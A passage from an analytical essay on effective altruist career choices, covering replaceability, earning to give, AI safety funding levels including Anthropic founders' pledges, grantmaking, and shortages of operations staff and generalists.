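| Banking and consultancy | Probably under 0.5 | Workers can easily move to other industries |
| Charities | Perhaps 0.5 to 1 | Workers want to stay even if pay falls |
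| Very specialised jobs, such as those at GiveWell | Close to 1 | The employer cannot find enough suitable people |

The contributor thought Gregory Lewis's estimate of 0.6 very reasonable for doctors who have already qualified. If the estimate for charities is even roughly right, MacAskill's figure of one life in ten is too pessimistic, although charities that fill their most useful posts first will gain less from an additional one.

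The table is based on little data. Most research on how employment responds to pay covers whole economies, and studies of single employers have produced conflicting estimates. One study found that a 1% rise in a hospital's pay increases the number of nurses willing to work there by 1.3 to 3.8%, and a later one found 0.1%. The model also assumes that all workers are equally skilled, so you can't use it to estimate how much better you are than the runner-up.

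Some employers do not seem to hire in the way the model assumes. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn gave the example of Jane Street, a trading firm popular with people earning to give. He said it hires everyone it finds who is good enough, so taking a job there would not keep anyone else from getting one. Paul Christiano replied in a comment that the firm has to set a standard and will probably raise it as more people go into finance. A new hire may therefore displace nobody this year but make it slightly harder for others to get in later. This seems right for a mature industry. A small organisation that is growing as fast as its managers can hire may take years to reach that point, as Todd told Koehler, and until then each suitable recruit is close to a full addition.

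In another comment on Kuhn's post, Todd estimated that each entrant adds 0.2 to 0.8 jobs. In 2020 he guessed that the average was about 0.5, a figure Koehler called "suspiciously convenient".

### The correction of 2015

In July 2015 Todd published a correction on the 80,000 Hours site. He said people were using replaceability to excuse harmful jobs and to dismiss jobs at good nonprofits, on the grounds that someone else would do the same harm or good. Both arguments require that nearly all of the harm or good would have happened anyway, and nobody had shown that. If half of a large benefit would have happened anyway, the other half is still large. Todd relied on general considerations like the ones above and gave no new labour-market figures, though he cited 80,000 Hours' earlier analysis of doctors as an example of the detailed work a confident claim would need.

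He withdrew only part of the idea. He still thought advisers made a serious mistake if they looked only at what people do directly, because someone who does a job worse than the runner-up would have can have no impact or even a negative one. He also still thought replaceability counted in favour of earning to give, but he now considered it a relatively weak argument and gave more weight to the flexibility of donations and to some people being unusually good at earning money.

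Todd apologised because some readers might have been put off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself. He admitted that in its early days 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful work. This is hard to reconcile with his comment under Kuhn's post that 80,000 Hours had never said your net direct impact in a harmful career is zero. He said that the full argument had been difficult to present, and that he had delayed the correction so he could publish a better analysis with it. Five years later he told Koehler that he still had only rough notes.

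Todd recommended that readers ask a potential employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. Otherwise, he told them to focus on whether the organisation does important work, whether the job would build useful skills and connections, and whether they are a good fit. This advice is sensible, but it still involves replaceability, because personal fit is a comparison with the other people who might do the job.

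### Harm that would happen anyway

The defence of Sophie working for an oil company holds only if she is fully replaceable there. MacAskill compared her to Jim, a character invented by Bernard Williams. Jim can save nineteen people by killing one person who would be killed anyway. Williams agreed that Jim should probably do it, and objected only that utilitarians make the choice look too easy.

Unlike Jim, Sophie doesn't know what will happen if she refuses. If her application adds even a fifth of a job to the industry on average, some of the harm would not have happened without her. If the company hired her because she was the best candidate, she may well help it produce more oil than the runner-up would. MacAskill suggested that she might produce less because she cares about the climate, but she would have to do so without losing the salary that justified taking the job.

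The formula also works for harm. Suppose Sophie would do 100 units of harm in the job and the runner-up would do 80. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance the post would stay empty if Sophie turned it down, and that the runner-up would do no good or harm elsewhere. Then Sophie adds 60 units of harm by taking the job, and her donations have to outweigh both that harm and the good she could have done in a different career.

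Many philosophers would object even if the runner-up were certain to do the same harm. Todd gave the example that if a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim first. MacAskill could reply that shooting first helps nobody, whereas Sophie's donations help a great many people. But then his argument depends mostly on the donations and very little on the fact that somebody else would take the job. Srinivasan's objection, that it matters morally what you do with your own life, also stands whether or not the post would be filled.

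A reply to MacAskill on Practical Ethics raised the worry that people can feel wholly responsible for the good their donations do, but less responsible for their share of a company's harm because so many others contribute to it. Replaceability makes this worse. Every engineer at an oil company can say that someone else would do her job, and if that excuses each of them, nobody is responsible for the oil they produce together. People use the same excuse for jobs at AI companies.

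### Asking what the whole community should do

Effective altruists often compete for jobs with people who share their aims and will change their own plans depending on who gets hired. In 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination*, from 2016, Todd argued that what happens if you turn a job down then depends on how these other people respond. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* develops this into what it calls a portfolio approach, in which you list the best opportunities open to the community, work out who should ideally take each one, and choose the job that moves people closest to that arrangement.

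The main idea is comparative advantage, which 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* illustrates with two people, Carlie and Dave. Carlie would achieve 2 units in research and 7 in outreach, and Dave 1 and 4. If there is room for only one person in each role, Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, for a total of 8 rather than the 6 they would achieve the other way round. Dave should therefore do research even though he is better at outreach and Carlie is better than him at research.

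The same reasoning applies to earning to give. Suppose there are thirty Carlies, who can each produce 3 units in direct work or donate $4, and thirty Daves, who can each produce 1 unit or donate $2. A direct worker costs $2. If all the Daves donate, they can pay for all the Carlies, who produce 90 units. If twenty Carlies donate instead, they can pay for the other ten Carlies and all the Daves, who together produce 60. So the Daves should earn to give even though they earn less, because the Carlies' advantage over them is larger in direct work.

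Todd faced a choice like this in the early days of 80,000 Hours, when he and a man called Matt could each have run the organisation or earned money to fund it. They compared their options and concluded that Todd would run it better and Matt would earn more. The comparison was relatively easy because there were two people and two roles, and each man knew what the other would do.

Most applicants don't have this information. If Dave is going to do outreach whatever happens, Carlie would add nothing by joining him, and should do research after all. 80,000 Hours concedes that in practice nobody can match all the available people to the important roles, since the ideal arrangement is very hard to know and not everyone is willing to move. It suggests asking hiring managers how much you would achieve in the role (*a*), how much the other candidates would achieve (*b*), and what they would do if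 they didn't get it (*r*). Thinking as a community improves on the simple view because it leads people to count *r*, but someone still has to estimate it.

*Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, a post by someone who talks to applicants at the Centre for Effective Altruism, recommends leaving more of this to employers. Some applicants thought they should stay in their jobs because they were the best in the world at, say, optimising their company's obscure database. But an effective altruist organisation may need a mediocre graphic designer more than the company needs a brilliant database specialist. Applicants rarely know who else is available, so they should apply and let the hiring manager compare them. This is good advice as far as *a* and *b* are concerned. But the manager knows much less about what the rejected candidates will do next, and has less reason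 to care, because another organisation gets the benefit.

It is also unclear whom to compare yourself with. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* gives the example of someone whose friends are all better at starting new projects. Within that group, this person should probably do something else. But so few people in effective altruism as a whole are willing and able to start good projects that this person may still be one of those who should. Many of the other candidates for work on AI risk are not effective altruists. The less they share your aims, the less you gain, by your own standards, from taking a job and freeing them to do something else.

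In *Doing good together*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts that some of the best ways of doing good require people to coordinate, but denies that we must therefore treat groups as agents in their own right. If she is right, choosing a job is still one person's decision, made in light of what others will do.

Dividing the credit is harder still. 80,000 Hours imagines that GiveWell does some research and another charity, The Life You Can Save, promotes it, raising $10 in donations that neither could have raised alone. Each can truthfully claim the whole $10 as its counterfactual impact, so donors might give each group $6, spending $12 to raise $10. Conversely, if either group would have done the promotion had the other not done it, neither gets any credit on the simple counterfactual view, even though somebody had to do it. 80,000 Hours suggests that donors assess the two groups as one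 when deciding whether the work is worth funding, but it has found no satisfactory rule for dividing the money between them. Its best proposal is to judge how hard each contribution would have been for another group to replicate, though it admits that this might just be counterfactual analysis again.

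## Is work on AI risk short of money or short of people?

Sophie's donations help only if the charity can find people worth hiring, so the choice between donating and direct work depends on whether the field is short of money or people. For work on AI risk, the usual answer was first people, then money, and has since mostly returned to people.

EA Forum's *Talent vs. funding constraints* illustrates the difference with two organisations of ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable to hire. The other has less than $1 million, just enough to cover its current costs, and can't afford to hire the good people who have offered to work for it. A donation would let the second organisation grow almost immediately but would do very little for the first.

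### The talent gap of 2015

Benjamin Todd argued in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) that most of the causes effective altruists cared about had talent gaps. He defined a field as having a talent gap if one more paid worker with a particular skill would produce much more progress than a donation equal to that worker's salary.

Todd's reply to the objection that employers short of staff should offer more money was that higher pay works slowly when people need years to learn the skill. Donors also need to trust the people they fund, because it is very hard to tell from day to day whether research on the dangers of AI is going well, and computer scientists who don't care about the problem may not even try to work on the important parts. Extra money therefore achieves much less once a donor has hired everyone who shares their aims.

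AI safety was one of Todd's examples. Two research centres, FHI and CSER, had raised large academic grants and might not find enough good researchers to fill the posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it thought would cover the remaining good proposals. Todd knew of other rich donors who wanted to fund safety researchers but thought there were too few of them. He expected the gap between funding and people to widen, because Open Philanthropy might eventually give away $8 billion and he saw nothing comparable that would increase the number of researchers.

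Todd used the same reasoning against Hurford's high estimate of how many people should earn to give. The estimate relied on the Against Malaria Foundation, which needs only a couple of people to spend millions of dollars. Todd pointed out that GiveWell had picked the charity because it lacked money, not staff. Someone who started from FHI instead would conclude that nearly everybody should do direct work.

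This is a good reply, but it also shows how much depends on the choice of example. Todd himself made exceptions for cash transfers to the poor and campaigns against factory farming. *EA doesn't have a talent gap* (2018) went further and treated each cause separately, so someone who prioritizes poverty might do best by donating, while someone with other priorities might not. 80,000 Hours corrected itself in *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, explaining that fields lack specific skills and are rarely short of talent in general. A field can therefore have a talent gap and still turn away many able applicants.

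### Forty-six billion dollars

In *Is effective altruism growing?* (80,000 Hours, July 2021), Todd tried to measure the imbalance between the movement's money and its people. He estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruist causes, up from about $10 billion in 2015. Moskovitz and Tuna accounted for $22.5 billion of this, and Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX for $16.5 billion. The movement had about 7,400 active members, and their number had recently grown by 10–20% a year, while the money had grown by 37% a year. But donors were giving away only about $420 million a year, or roughly 1% of the money committed.

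Todd illustrated how large the surplus of money might be by assuming that donors would employ 30% of the members at $100,000 each and could spend 2% of their capital a year without depleting it. He called the numbers semi-made-up. The last row below repeats his calculation without FTX.

| | Committed money | Members | Yearly income | Cost of employing 30% | Yearly surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
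| 2015 | $10 billion | 2,500 | $200 million | $75 million | $125 million |
| 2021 | $50 billion | 7,500 | $1,000 million | $225 million | $775 million |
| 2021 without FTX | $33.5 billion | 7,500 | $670 million | $225 million | $445 million |

Todd concluded that the movement most needed people who could turn money into projects: researchers with ideas for large projects, managers who could run them, and grantmakers who could judge which ones to fund. He would typically choose one more good person for such a role over a donor giving $3 million a year, and often over one giving $10 million. He wrote that Bankman-Fried's success was arguably a huge vindication of earning to give, but that it had made everyone else's donations less valuable. He also warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a crash.

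FTX went bankrupt sixteen months later. Nonprofits that had counted on grants from the Future Fund, FTX's grant programme, never received them, and others faced demands to return money they had received, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. The table measures wealth, and more than half of the surplus in it survives this loss. But organisations pay salaries out of grants, and a donor worth $20 billion may still give a particular organisation nothing.

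### What the largest funder left out

By the end of 2024, work on AI risk seemed to be short of money. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Todd (2024) wrote that the field had grown quickly since ChatGPT appeared and that funding had not kept up. He had just advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which asks outside recommenders how to distribute its grants. SFF had planned to give between $5 million and $15 million in that round, but it gave over $19 million and still had good applications left to fund.

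He thought the main cause was that Good Ventures, advised by Open Philanthropy, provided more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety and had stopped funding several areas. These included many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds can be sentient, outreach to high schools, and the rationality community around LessWrong. Many think tanks outside the United States also didn't take its money because they didn't want to seem under American influence.

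Todd guessed that groups like these had access to only about a quarter of the available money, and that they had faced a higher bar in the SFF round, where a project had to look 1.5 to 3 times as good per dollar to get a grant. A donor who chose well among the rejected projects could therefore hope to achieve more per dollar than Good Ventures did with its last grant. This depends on why Good Ventures had stayed away. If it avoided a think tank to protect its own reputation, the think tank may be an excellent place to donate, but if it had looked closely and thought the work was poor, the higher bar may be deserved.

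Another SFF recommender, the blogger thezvi (2025), had a similar impression. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, he recalled struggling to find worthy applications in 2021, finding plenty in 2024, and finding more in 2025 than the fund could support. The two men read many of the same applications, so their impressions aren't independent, but they do suggest that the shortage of good projects had ended, at least in the opinion of people with money to give away.

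In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's technical team decided that better AI models had made safety experiments more practical, and that progress now depended on money and people rather than on finding useful lines of research. Open Philanthropy published a detailed call for proposals, and its grants for technical safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). There were more than 200 of these grants. The increase counts against Todd's 2015 view that extra money would buy little safety research, though it is too early to know what the grants have produced.

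### Anthropic's billions

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to give over $1 billion in 2026, nearly all of it from Good Ventures. As recently as March, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that its AI grants might not rise dramatically this year, because creating new organisations would take up so much of his staff's time.

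Even $1 billion is small compared with what Anthropic's founders have promised. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, a pledge the Associated Press valued at $112 billion. In February, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer estimated that the same pledge was worth $37.8 billion.

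The $112 billion figure is easy to check against the founders' holdings. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists these from the prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares. They total about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options. The offer price was $83, and the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $88.30 on 20 November, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The last row shows the result if the price fell 80% below the offer price, the kind of fall Todd had warned about with FTX.

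| Share price | Founders' equity | 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| $111.50 (first trade) | $190 billion | $152 billion |
| $88.30 (20 November) | $150 billion | $120 billion |
| $83 (offer price) | $141 billion | $113 billion |
| $16.60 (80% below the offer) | $28 billion | $23 billion |

The founders can also change their minds. The title of Canelakes's (2026) Fortune article, *Voluntary, revocable*, comes from the fine print of the pledge. Nobody can sue a founder who decides to keep the money, so charities should not borrow against the pledge.

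Anthropic's staff have made pledges too, and the company has promised to add three dollars for every dollar that longer-serving employees donate and one for every dollar from newer ones. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion and that the company's contribution could reach $53 billion. These sums also depend on the share price and on whether people keep their promises. Some of the shares may go into donor-advised funds, accounts from which the donor recommends grants later, so a completed donation may not reach a working charity for years.

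Most of the money isn't available yet. Anthropic employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, they must set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days before selling. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists a long series of release dates. The largest early release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is sooner. That means mid-May at the latest, which fits the Associated Press's report that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring.

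Not all of this money is for AI safety. Anthropic has also set aside 5% of its shares, which TechCrunch values at roughly $80 billion, for a Public Benefit Fund. Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the fund might help with AI's effects on jobs, and that safety research will continue inside the company. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that employees will favour effective altruist and AI safety groups. But global health and animal charities are hoping for the same donations, and one founder plans to give to a savings programme for American children.

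Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could together give away $37–100 billion a year. If even 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $2–5 billion a year, which would greatly increase its funding. 80,000 Hours thinks that all philanthropic funding for AI safety up to mid-2026 came to less than $5 billion.

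### What a grantmaker does

A grantmaker finds people who might do useful work, judges whether they are likely to succeed, and recommends how much to give them and on what conditions. Some grants start with a public call, which can attract 500 proposals. Others start when the grantmaker notices that nobody is doing something important and looks for a founder to do it.

Much of grantmaking is judging people. In an example 80,000 Hours blended from several real cases, an applicant's last project collapsed because they screamed at their staff, but they have since had anger management training and seem to get on with their new team. The grantmaker has to decide whether to take the risk, whom to ask about it, and how to monitor the grant afterwards. Calculations help with parts of a decision, such as estimating the odds that a bill will pass, but grantmakers in AI safety mostly rely on rules of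 thumb, conversations with colleagues, the results of similar grants and gut feeling.

A good grantmaker can also shape a project. Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient Giving, suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, start a fellowship in practical policy skills. The group had already considered the idea, and went ahead because of his advice and a grant. Coefficient Giving also funded two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab to found an organisation. Both had other job offers, and Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving thinks they would probably have given up the project if the grant had come later.

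Grantmaking suits people who know the field, write clearly and can decide quickly on poor information. It is stressful, because refusing a grant can put people out of work and making a bad one can do harm. Grantmakers have little control over how their grants turn out, and some miss doing the kind of work they fund. In its review of the career, 80,000 Hours thinks it may be the best option for anyone well suited to it. The review's author used to work for Coefficient Giving, as a note on the page discloses.

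### The dispute over idle money

When Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, advertised for new AI grantmakers in May 2026, he said each would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If he hired one fewer, he said, that money would usually go unspent for another year. He added that when a strong candidate turned down an offer, the post often stayed empty, so *p* in the earlier formula would be close to 1.

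Even so, a grantmaker's counterfactual impact is smaller than the $30 million she handles. Suppose the money would have gone out a year later without her, and a project does 20% more good if it starts a year sooner. Then granting $30 million now is worth about as much as having an extra $6 million to grant next year. The gain is larger if the backlog lasts for several years, and far larger if advanced AI arrives before anyone has spent the money. It is smaller if waiting would have let the funder choose better projects.

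A commenter named Scott, who sometimes advises the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), doubted that funders had to wait to spend the money. He thought Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could each use another $10 million. SFF takes on temporary recommenders who look into applicants for a month or two, then use common sense to direct millions of dollars. Scott argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do it too, and if it doesn't, SFF is doing harm and should stop.

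Muehlhauser gave four reasons why an organisation might be short of money even though Coefficient Giving thought well of it:

- It wants several funders, and money from the others is harder to get.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard.
- It has only recently become able to spend more, and the staff can't reassess every group every few months.
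- It is already in the queue for a larger grant, and nobody has had time to look at it.

He added that Scott's information might sometimes be out of date because a group might just have won a large grant. Another reader noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, mostly within the past year.

The third and fourth replies support Muehlhauser's claim, since in both cases there is money but too few staff to handle it. But Scott's remedy of giving well-known groups a quick top-up without a full investigation could also apply. Coefficient Giving had already simplified its approvals for the technical call in 2025. The second reply describes a choice about standards, which more staff would change only if they disagreed with the old staff. Outsiders would also find this reply hard to check because so many decisions rest on judgement. The first reply describes a problem that Coefficient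 Giving can't solve with its own money, however many people it hires.

Muehlhauser had a better argument for hiring. He expected the new staff to spend most of their time on strategy and on finding founders for new organisations, which takes much longer than answering applications. Berger's letter shows how well an early grant can turn out. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety. If grantmakers are needed mainly for this kind of work, the amount of money they move in the first year is a poor measure of their value, because starting organisations is the slowest way to move money.

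The field has a talent gap by Todd's definition, and the size of that gap depends partly on what funders are willing to pay. Berger wrote that some of the people he wants to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at an AI company, and see that work as comparably useful. Coefficient Giving won't match those salaries, though it is considering raising its own. Muehlhauser said that new graduates can do the job, but that he can hire only so many before he needs more experienced managers.

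### What an ordinary donor adds

If a nurse gives $5,000 to an organisation that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have funded in full, Coefficient Giving can spend that $5,000 on its next-best project instead. If its staff are too busy to find one, the money stays unspent until they do. She will usually do more good by giving to projects that the large funders can't fund, have decided not to fund, or haven't looked at.

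A donor can also give before new donors arrive. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, a former Google engineer, argued that a donation is worth more now than next year if a great deal of money is about to reach the charities the donor cares about. Transformer reported that he expected to follow this reasoning himself. Todd had made a similar point a year earlier, predicting that new donors would cover the most pressing funding gaps within a couple of years.

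The argument holds only if the new money goes to the same charities as yours and those charities can't spend it in advance. A group that is sure of a large grant in June can spend its reserves in January, and then an early donation adds little. Since FTX collapsed, few groups will take that risk based on a revocable pledge. The restrictions on selling shares also mean that the winter of 2026–27 is still early in Kaufman's sense. The argument would fail if much better uses for money appeared later, such as large automated AI safety research projects, and Todd thought that was possible too.

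Politics is a clearer case, because the law bars foundations from contributing to political campaigns. In September 2026 the blog Astral Codex Ten said that billionaires had most of the obvious causes covered, but that candidates and some partisan groups can't accept certain kinds of institutional money and need small donors. Anthropic has said that the shares in its Public Benefit Fund won't pay for lobbying or political giving either. Donors would still need to find out which candidates are good, and the blog didn't yet have a list.

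Some organisations also need money from people with no stake in AI. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the writing of that policy, has noted that the company's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A group that tests Anthropic's models will look more independent if its money comes from many people unconnected to the company. Anthropic's staff may also not want to fund groups that seek to halt AI development. Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing her organisation money in order to serve Anthropic's interests. Transformer, which reported the accusation, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

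Independence also matters for the field's finances. In 2021 Todd advised donors to hold different investments from the movement's billionaires, so that they wouldn't all lose their money at the same time. Today the pledges from Anthropic's founders and the donations from its staff all depend on the company's share price. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Tuna have moved their stake into a nonprofit. The nurse would still have her salary if AI shares collapsed.

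Finally, a donor may know something that the large funders don't. Todd compared small donors to angel investors, who back companies before the big funds notice them. Open Philanthropy could easily miss a new organisation asking for less than $250,000, or a person who needed money within a week. thezvi adds that funders have often turned down well-known unfunded projects for a reason, which is much less likely with a project that only the donor has heard of. Finding such a project takes time and judgement, so a donor who does this rather than picking a name from a public list supplies a little of the grantmaking labour that the field lacks, as well as money.

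### A small share of a large total

A $10,000 donation pays for the same few weeks of a researcher's time whether everyone else gives $10 million or $1 billion, so it can matter even when it is only 0.001% of the total. How useful those weeks are depends on which projects still lack money.

A common simple model assumes that each doubling of a field's budget does the same amount of good. If the budget is *M* and a constant *k* reflects how much good money can do in the field, then

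good done = *k* · ln *M*

and a small gift *g* adds about *k* · *g*/*M*. The donor's share of the total, *g*/*M*, does appear in the answer, but only multiplied by *k*. If each doubling of the budget noticeably cuts the risk of a catastrophe, then *k* is enormous and a minute share of the budget can be worth more than the whole budget of a village fête.

In the model, if the budget rises from $400 million to $1 billion and nothing else changes, each extra dollar does 60% less good, which is a reason to worry about growth. But *k* can change too. Coefficient Giving increased its technical grants because better AI models had made the research more productive, which would raise *k*. And *M* should include only money that could go to the project in question. For a think tank that Good Ventures won't fund, *M* excludes Good Ventures' billion and may be a few million dollars.

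This reasoning can be pushed too far. thezvi warns that if donors consider only what their own last dollar will do, organisations learn to put their best work at risk to attract it, while those that keep costs low and protect their core work lose out. Berger has a related worry about his own organisation. Some of its best grants were far above its usual standard, but carefully comparing marginal grants would never have produced them, because staff first had to recruit a founder and more or less build the grantee themselves.

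### Earning to give for AI safety now

On these figures, anyone who could be a good grantmaker should probably not earn to give. Kaufman used to donate about $125,000 a year. A grantmaker who moves $30 million would do more good than he did by making that money just 0.5% more useful. The same may be true of people who could found or run the organisations funders are looking for. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving was offering founders up to $20 million to build a new safety organisation, and more for teams with a strong record.

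Few people have those options, and for everyone else the answer depends heavily on when they can give. Someone who already has a high salary can donate this winter, before most of Anthropic's employees can sell their shares, and can fund campaigns and critics that those employees may never support. That is a good reason to donate, and to stay in a well-paid job if nothing more useful is available. The case for a student entering finance for the sake of AI safety is much weaker, because she would make her largest donations in the 2030s, when the field may have billions of dollars a year and it may be too late for safety work to make much difference.

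But the coming abundance of money isn't certain. In 2021 Todd expected the surplus to last at least five years. Three and a half years later, he was listing good AI safety groups that needed donations.

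## Do organisations need operations staff and other generalists?

A research group with a large new grant can't turn it into research until somebody has hired the researchers, arranged their visas, found them desks and set up a payroll. This is operations work, and people in the field call someone who can do many kinds of it a generalist. They also use the term for people who run training programmes, manage teams and start organisations.

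80,000 Hours' *Operations management in high-impact organisations* lists budgets, contracts, legal compliance and running the office among the tasks of operations staff. Operations staff also organise conferences. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who managed operations staff at the Oxford research centre FHI, thought that one conference in Puerto Rico had probably done more for AI safety than any single piece of recent research.

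Senior jobs involve more strategy. According to 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a chief operating officer helps make an organisation's main decisions and builds the systems to carry them out. A chief of staff takes work off the chief executive. One chief of staff led an important hiring round and drafted the chief executive's public statements, so the chief executive could focus on more urgent questions. Programme managers run fellowships, workshops and events, and research managers plan projects, set goals and review papers.

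### The multiplier argument

The usual case for this work is that it multiplies what other people achieve. Suppose eight researchers each lose 20% of their week to invoices, room bookings and broken laptops. Together they do 6.4 researchers' worth of research. An operations manager who cuts the loss to 5% raises that to 7.6, a gain of 1.2. A ninth researcher who also lost 20% of the week would add only 0.8.

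In general, if *n* researchers lose a share *s* of their time without an operations manager and a share *t* with one, then

gain = *n*(*s* − *t*)

while one more researcher adds 1 − *s*. With the invented figures above, the operations manager is the better hire once there are six researchers. The 5% is not fanciful. 80,000 Hours says that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spend more than 95% of their working time on research, and credits the operations team, though it gives no figure for what they managed before.

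This assumes that without the manager, the researchers would do the administration themselves. If the group could easily hire someone else who would cut the loss to 8%, most of the gain would have happened anyway.

| Researchers | Gain if the post would stay empty | Gain if someone else would cut the loss to 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 0.6 |

So an employer with eight researchers has a good reason to create the post, but an applicant still has to ask who would fill it otherwise. In the earlier formula for replaceability, the multiplier raises both *a*, your output in the job, and *b*, the runner-up's. The same correction applies to research jobs. If the next candidate for the ninth research post is 90% as good as you, you add only 0.08 by taking it, so a job where you add 0.24 may still be the better offer.

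The gain can be much larger if a missing manager stops the organisation growing. Suppose the group has the money for four more researchers but can't hire them until it finds a head of operations, which will take a year. Someone who starts in the post today adds nearly four researcher-years of work. But a second operations manager for the original eight researchers could recover at most another 0.4 researcher-years. A bad operations manager can do real damage by paying people late or mishandling a visa, which is partly why organisations hesitate to give the work to interns.

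### The bottleneck of 2018

Todd and Duda (2018), in *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism*, ranked operations among the highest-impact roles in the movement. In 2017, 80,000 Hours had asked leaders of effective altruist organisations which skills they most needed. Operations scored 23 across needs at the leaders' own organisations and in the movement as a whole, behind generalist research (33), management (33) and government expertise (29). The survey is better evidence that operations was a bottleneck than that it was the worst one.

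80,000 Hours also thought that people undervalued operations work. Malo Bourgon, then MIRI's chief operating officer, said that people who are good at it seldom realise how rare the skill is. He said they assume anyone could replace them, so they choose to earn money instead.

One reply was that every company has operations staff, so charities could recruit from business and leave committed altruists free for other work. 80,000 Hours accepted this for accounting and legal advice but said it usually hadn't worked for other operations roles. In its experience, people with little interest in effective altruism were much more likely to leave, and they found it harder to make decisions that depended on the organisation's values, such as how much legal risk to take over a visa. *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations* adds that shared values should matter less as an organisation grows, because each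 new person has less effect on its culture.

80,000 Hours later added a note to the top of the article saying that the need had eased. More people in the movement had become interested in operations, partly because of the article. Several hiring rounds had gone well, and the remaining jobs had become more competitive. Employers were also finding it easier to fill jobs with people from outside the movement, which suggests that the original article was too pessimistic about outsiders.

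By January 2022, employers disagreed about whether the shortage had returned. A recruiter at Open Philanthropy heard more requests for operations candidates than for any other kind. Someone who had hired for two fully remote organisations had never noticed a shortage, even in 2018, and now saw about ten highly skilled candidates per round. They thought remote employers could recruit from a much larger pool than those in San Francisco or Oxford, but accepted that other organisations were struggling. A former operations worker at a Berkeley research centre rated the need at 5 out of 10 for junior project managers and 9 for chiefs of staff. 80,000 Hours said it might have to revise its note again.

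The article is still online under a milder title. It now says that funding growth in 2021 and 2022 has increased the need for operations staff, but much of that money disappeared with FTX. A claimed shortage can therefore become out of date within two years, in either direction, which matters to anyone who spends that long retraining.

### What employers have reported since 2025

In August 2025 Chris Clay argued that the field trains too many of its newcomers for research. He had spent about thirty hours on the question and talked to some two dozen people. He counted more than twenty full-time fellowships in AI safety, only three of them for people who didn't want to be researchers. He also cited a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, who thought the most valuable skills to recruit were leadership, policy expertise and media engagement.

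The survey is weak evidence for a shortage of programme managers. It covered effective altruism as a whole. A commenter also pointed out that strategy and government expertise are different skills from management, and that people were already putting a lot of effort into training for policy.

Clay's account of how the imbalance sustains itself is more persuasive. Somebody who completes a research fellowship learns about the field, meets employers and proves their commitment, which gives them an advantage even for jobs that involve no research. Clay compared a researcher who had worked up to managing other researchers with an experienced manager from a technology company who had moved to AI safety in mid-career. He thought employers would unfairly trust the researcher more. The commenter, who had done a lot of hiring, said they would also choose the researcher, because a technical person can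 learn to manage adequately but a manager can't easily learn enough of the science to set priorities. That is a good reason for a research team, but a much weaker one for a group that runs conferences.

In April 2026, Kairos, which supports university groups and runs a research mentoring programme, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, said they believed a shortage of generalists was now holding the field back more than a shortage of researchers. They drew on two years of running training programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about thirty senior leaders. They reported that an advertisement for a research job often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while one for a non-research job may attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who are competent, committed to the mission and familiar enough with AI safety.

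They also expected research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and other fellowships to train about 300. But they estimated that the field has a few thousand researchers and a few hundred generalists, so the mix of trainees roughly matches the mix of jobs and is only weak evidence that generalists are in short supply. The lack of suitable applicants is much better evidence. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that IAPS, a policy research group, received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for the job of helping to run it.

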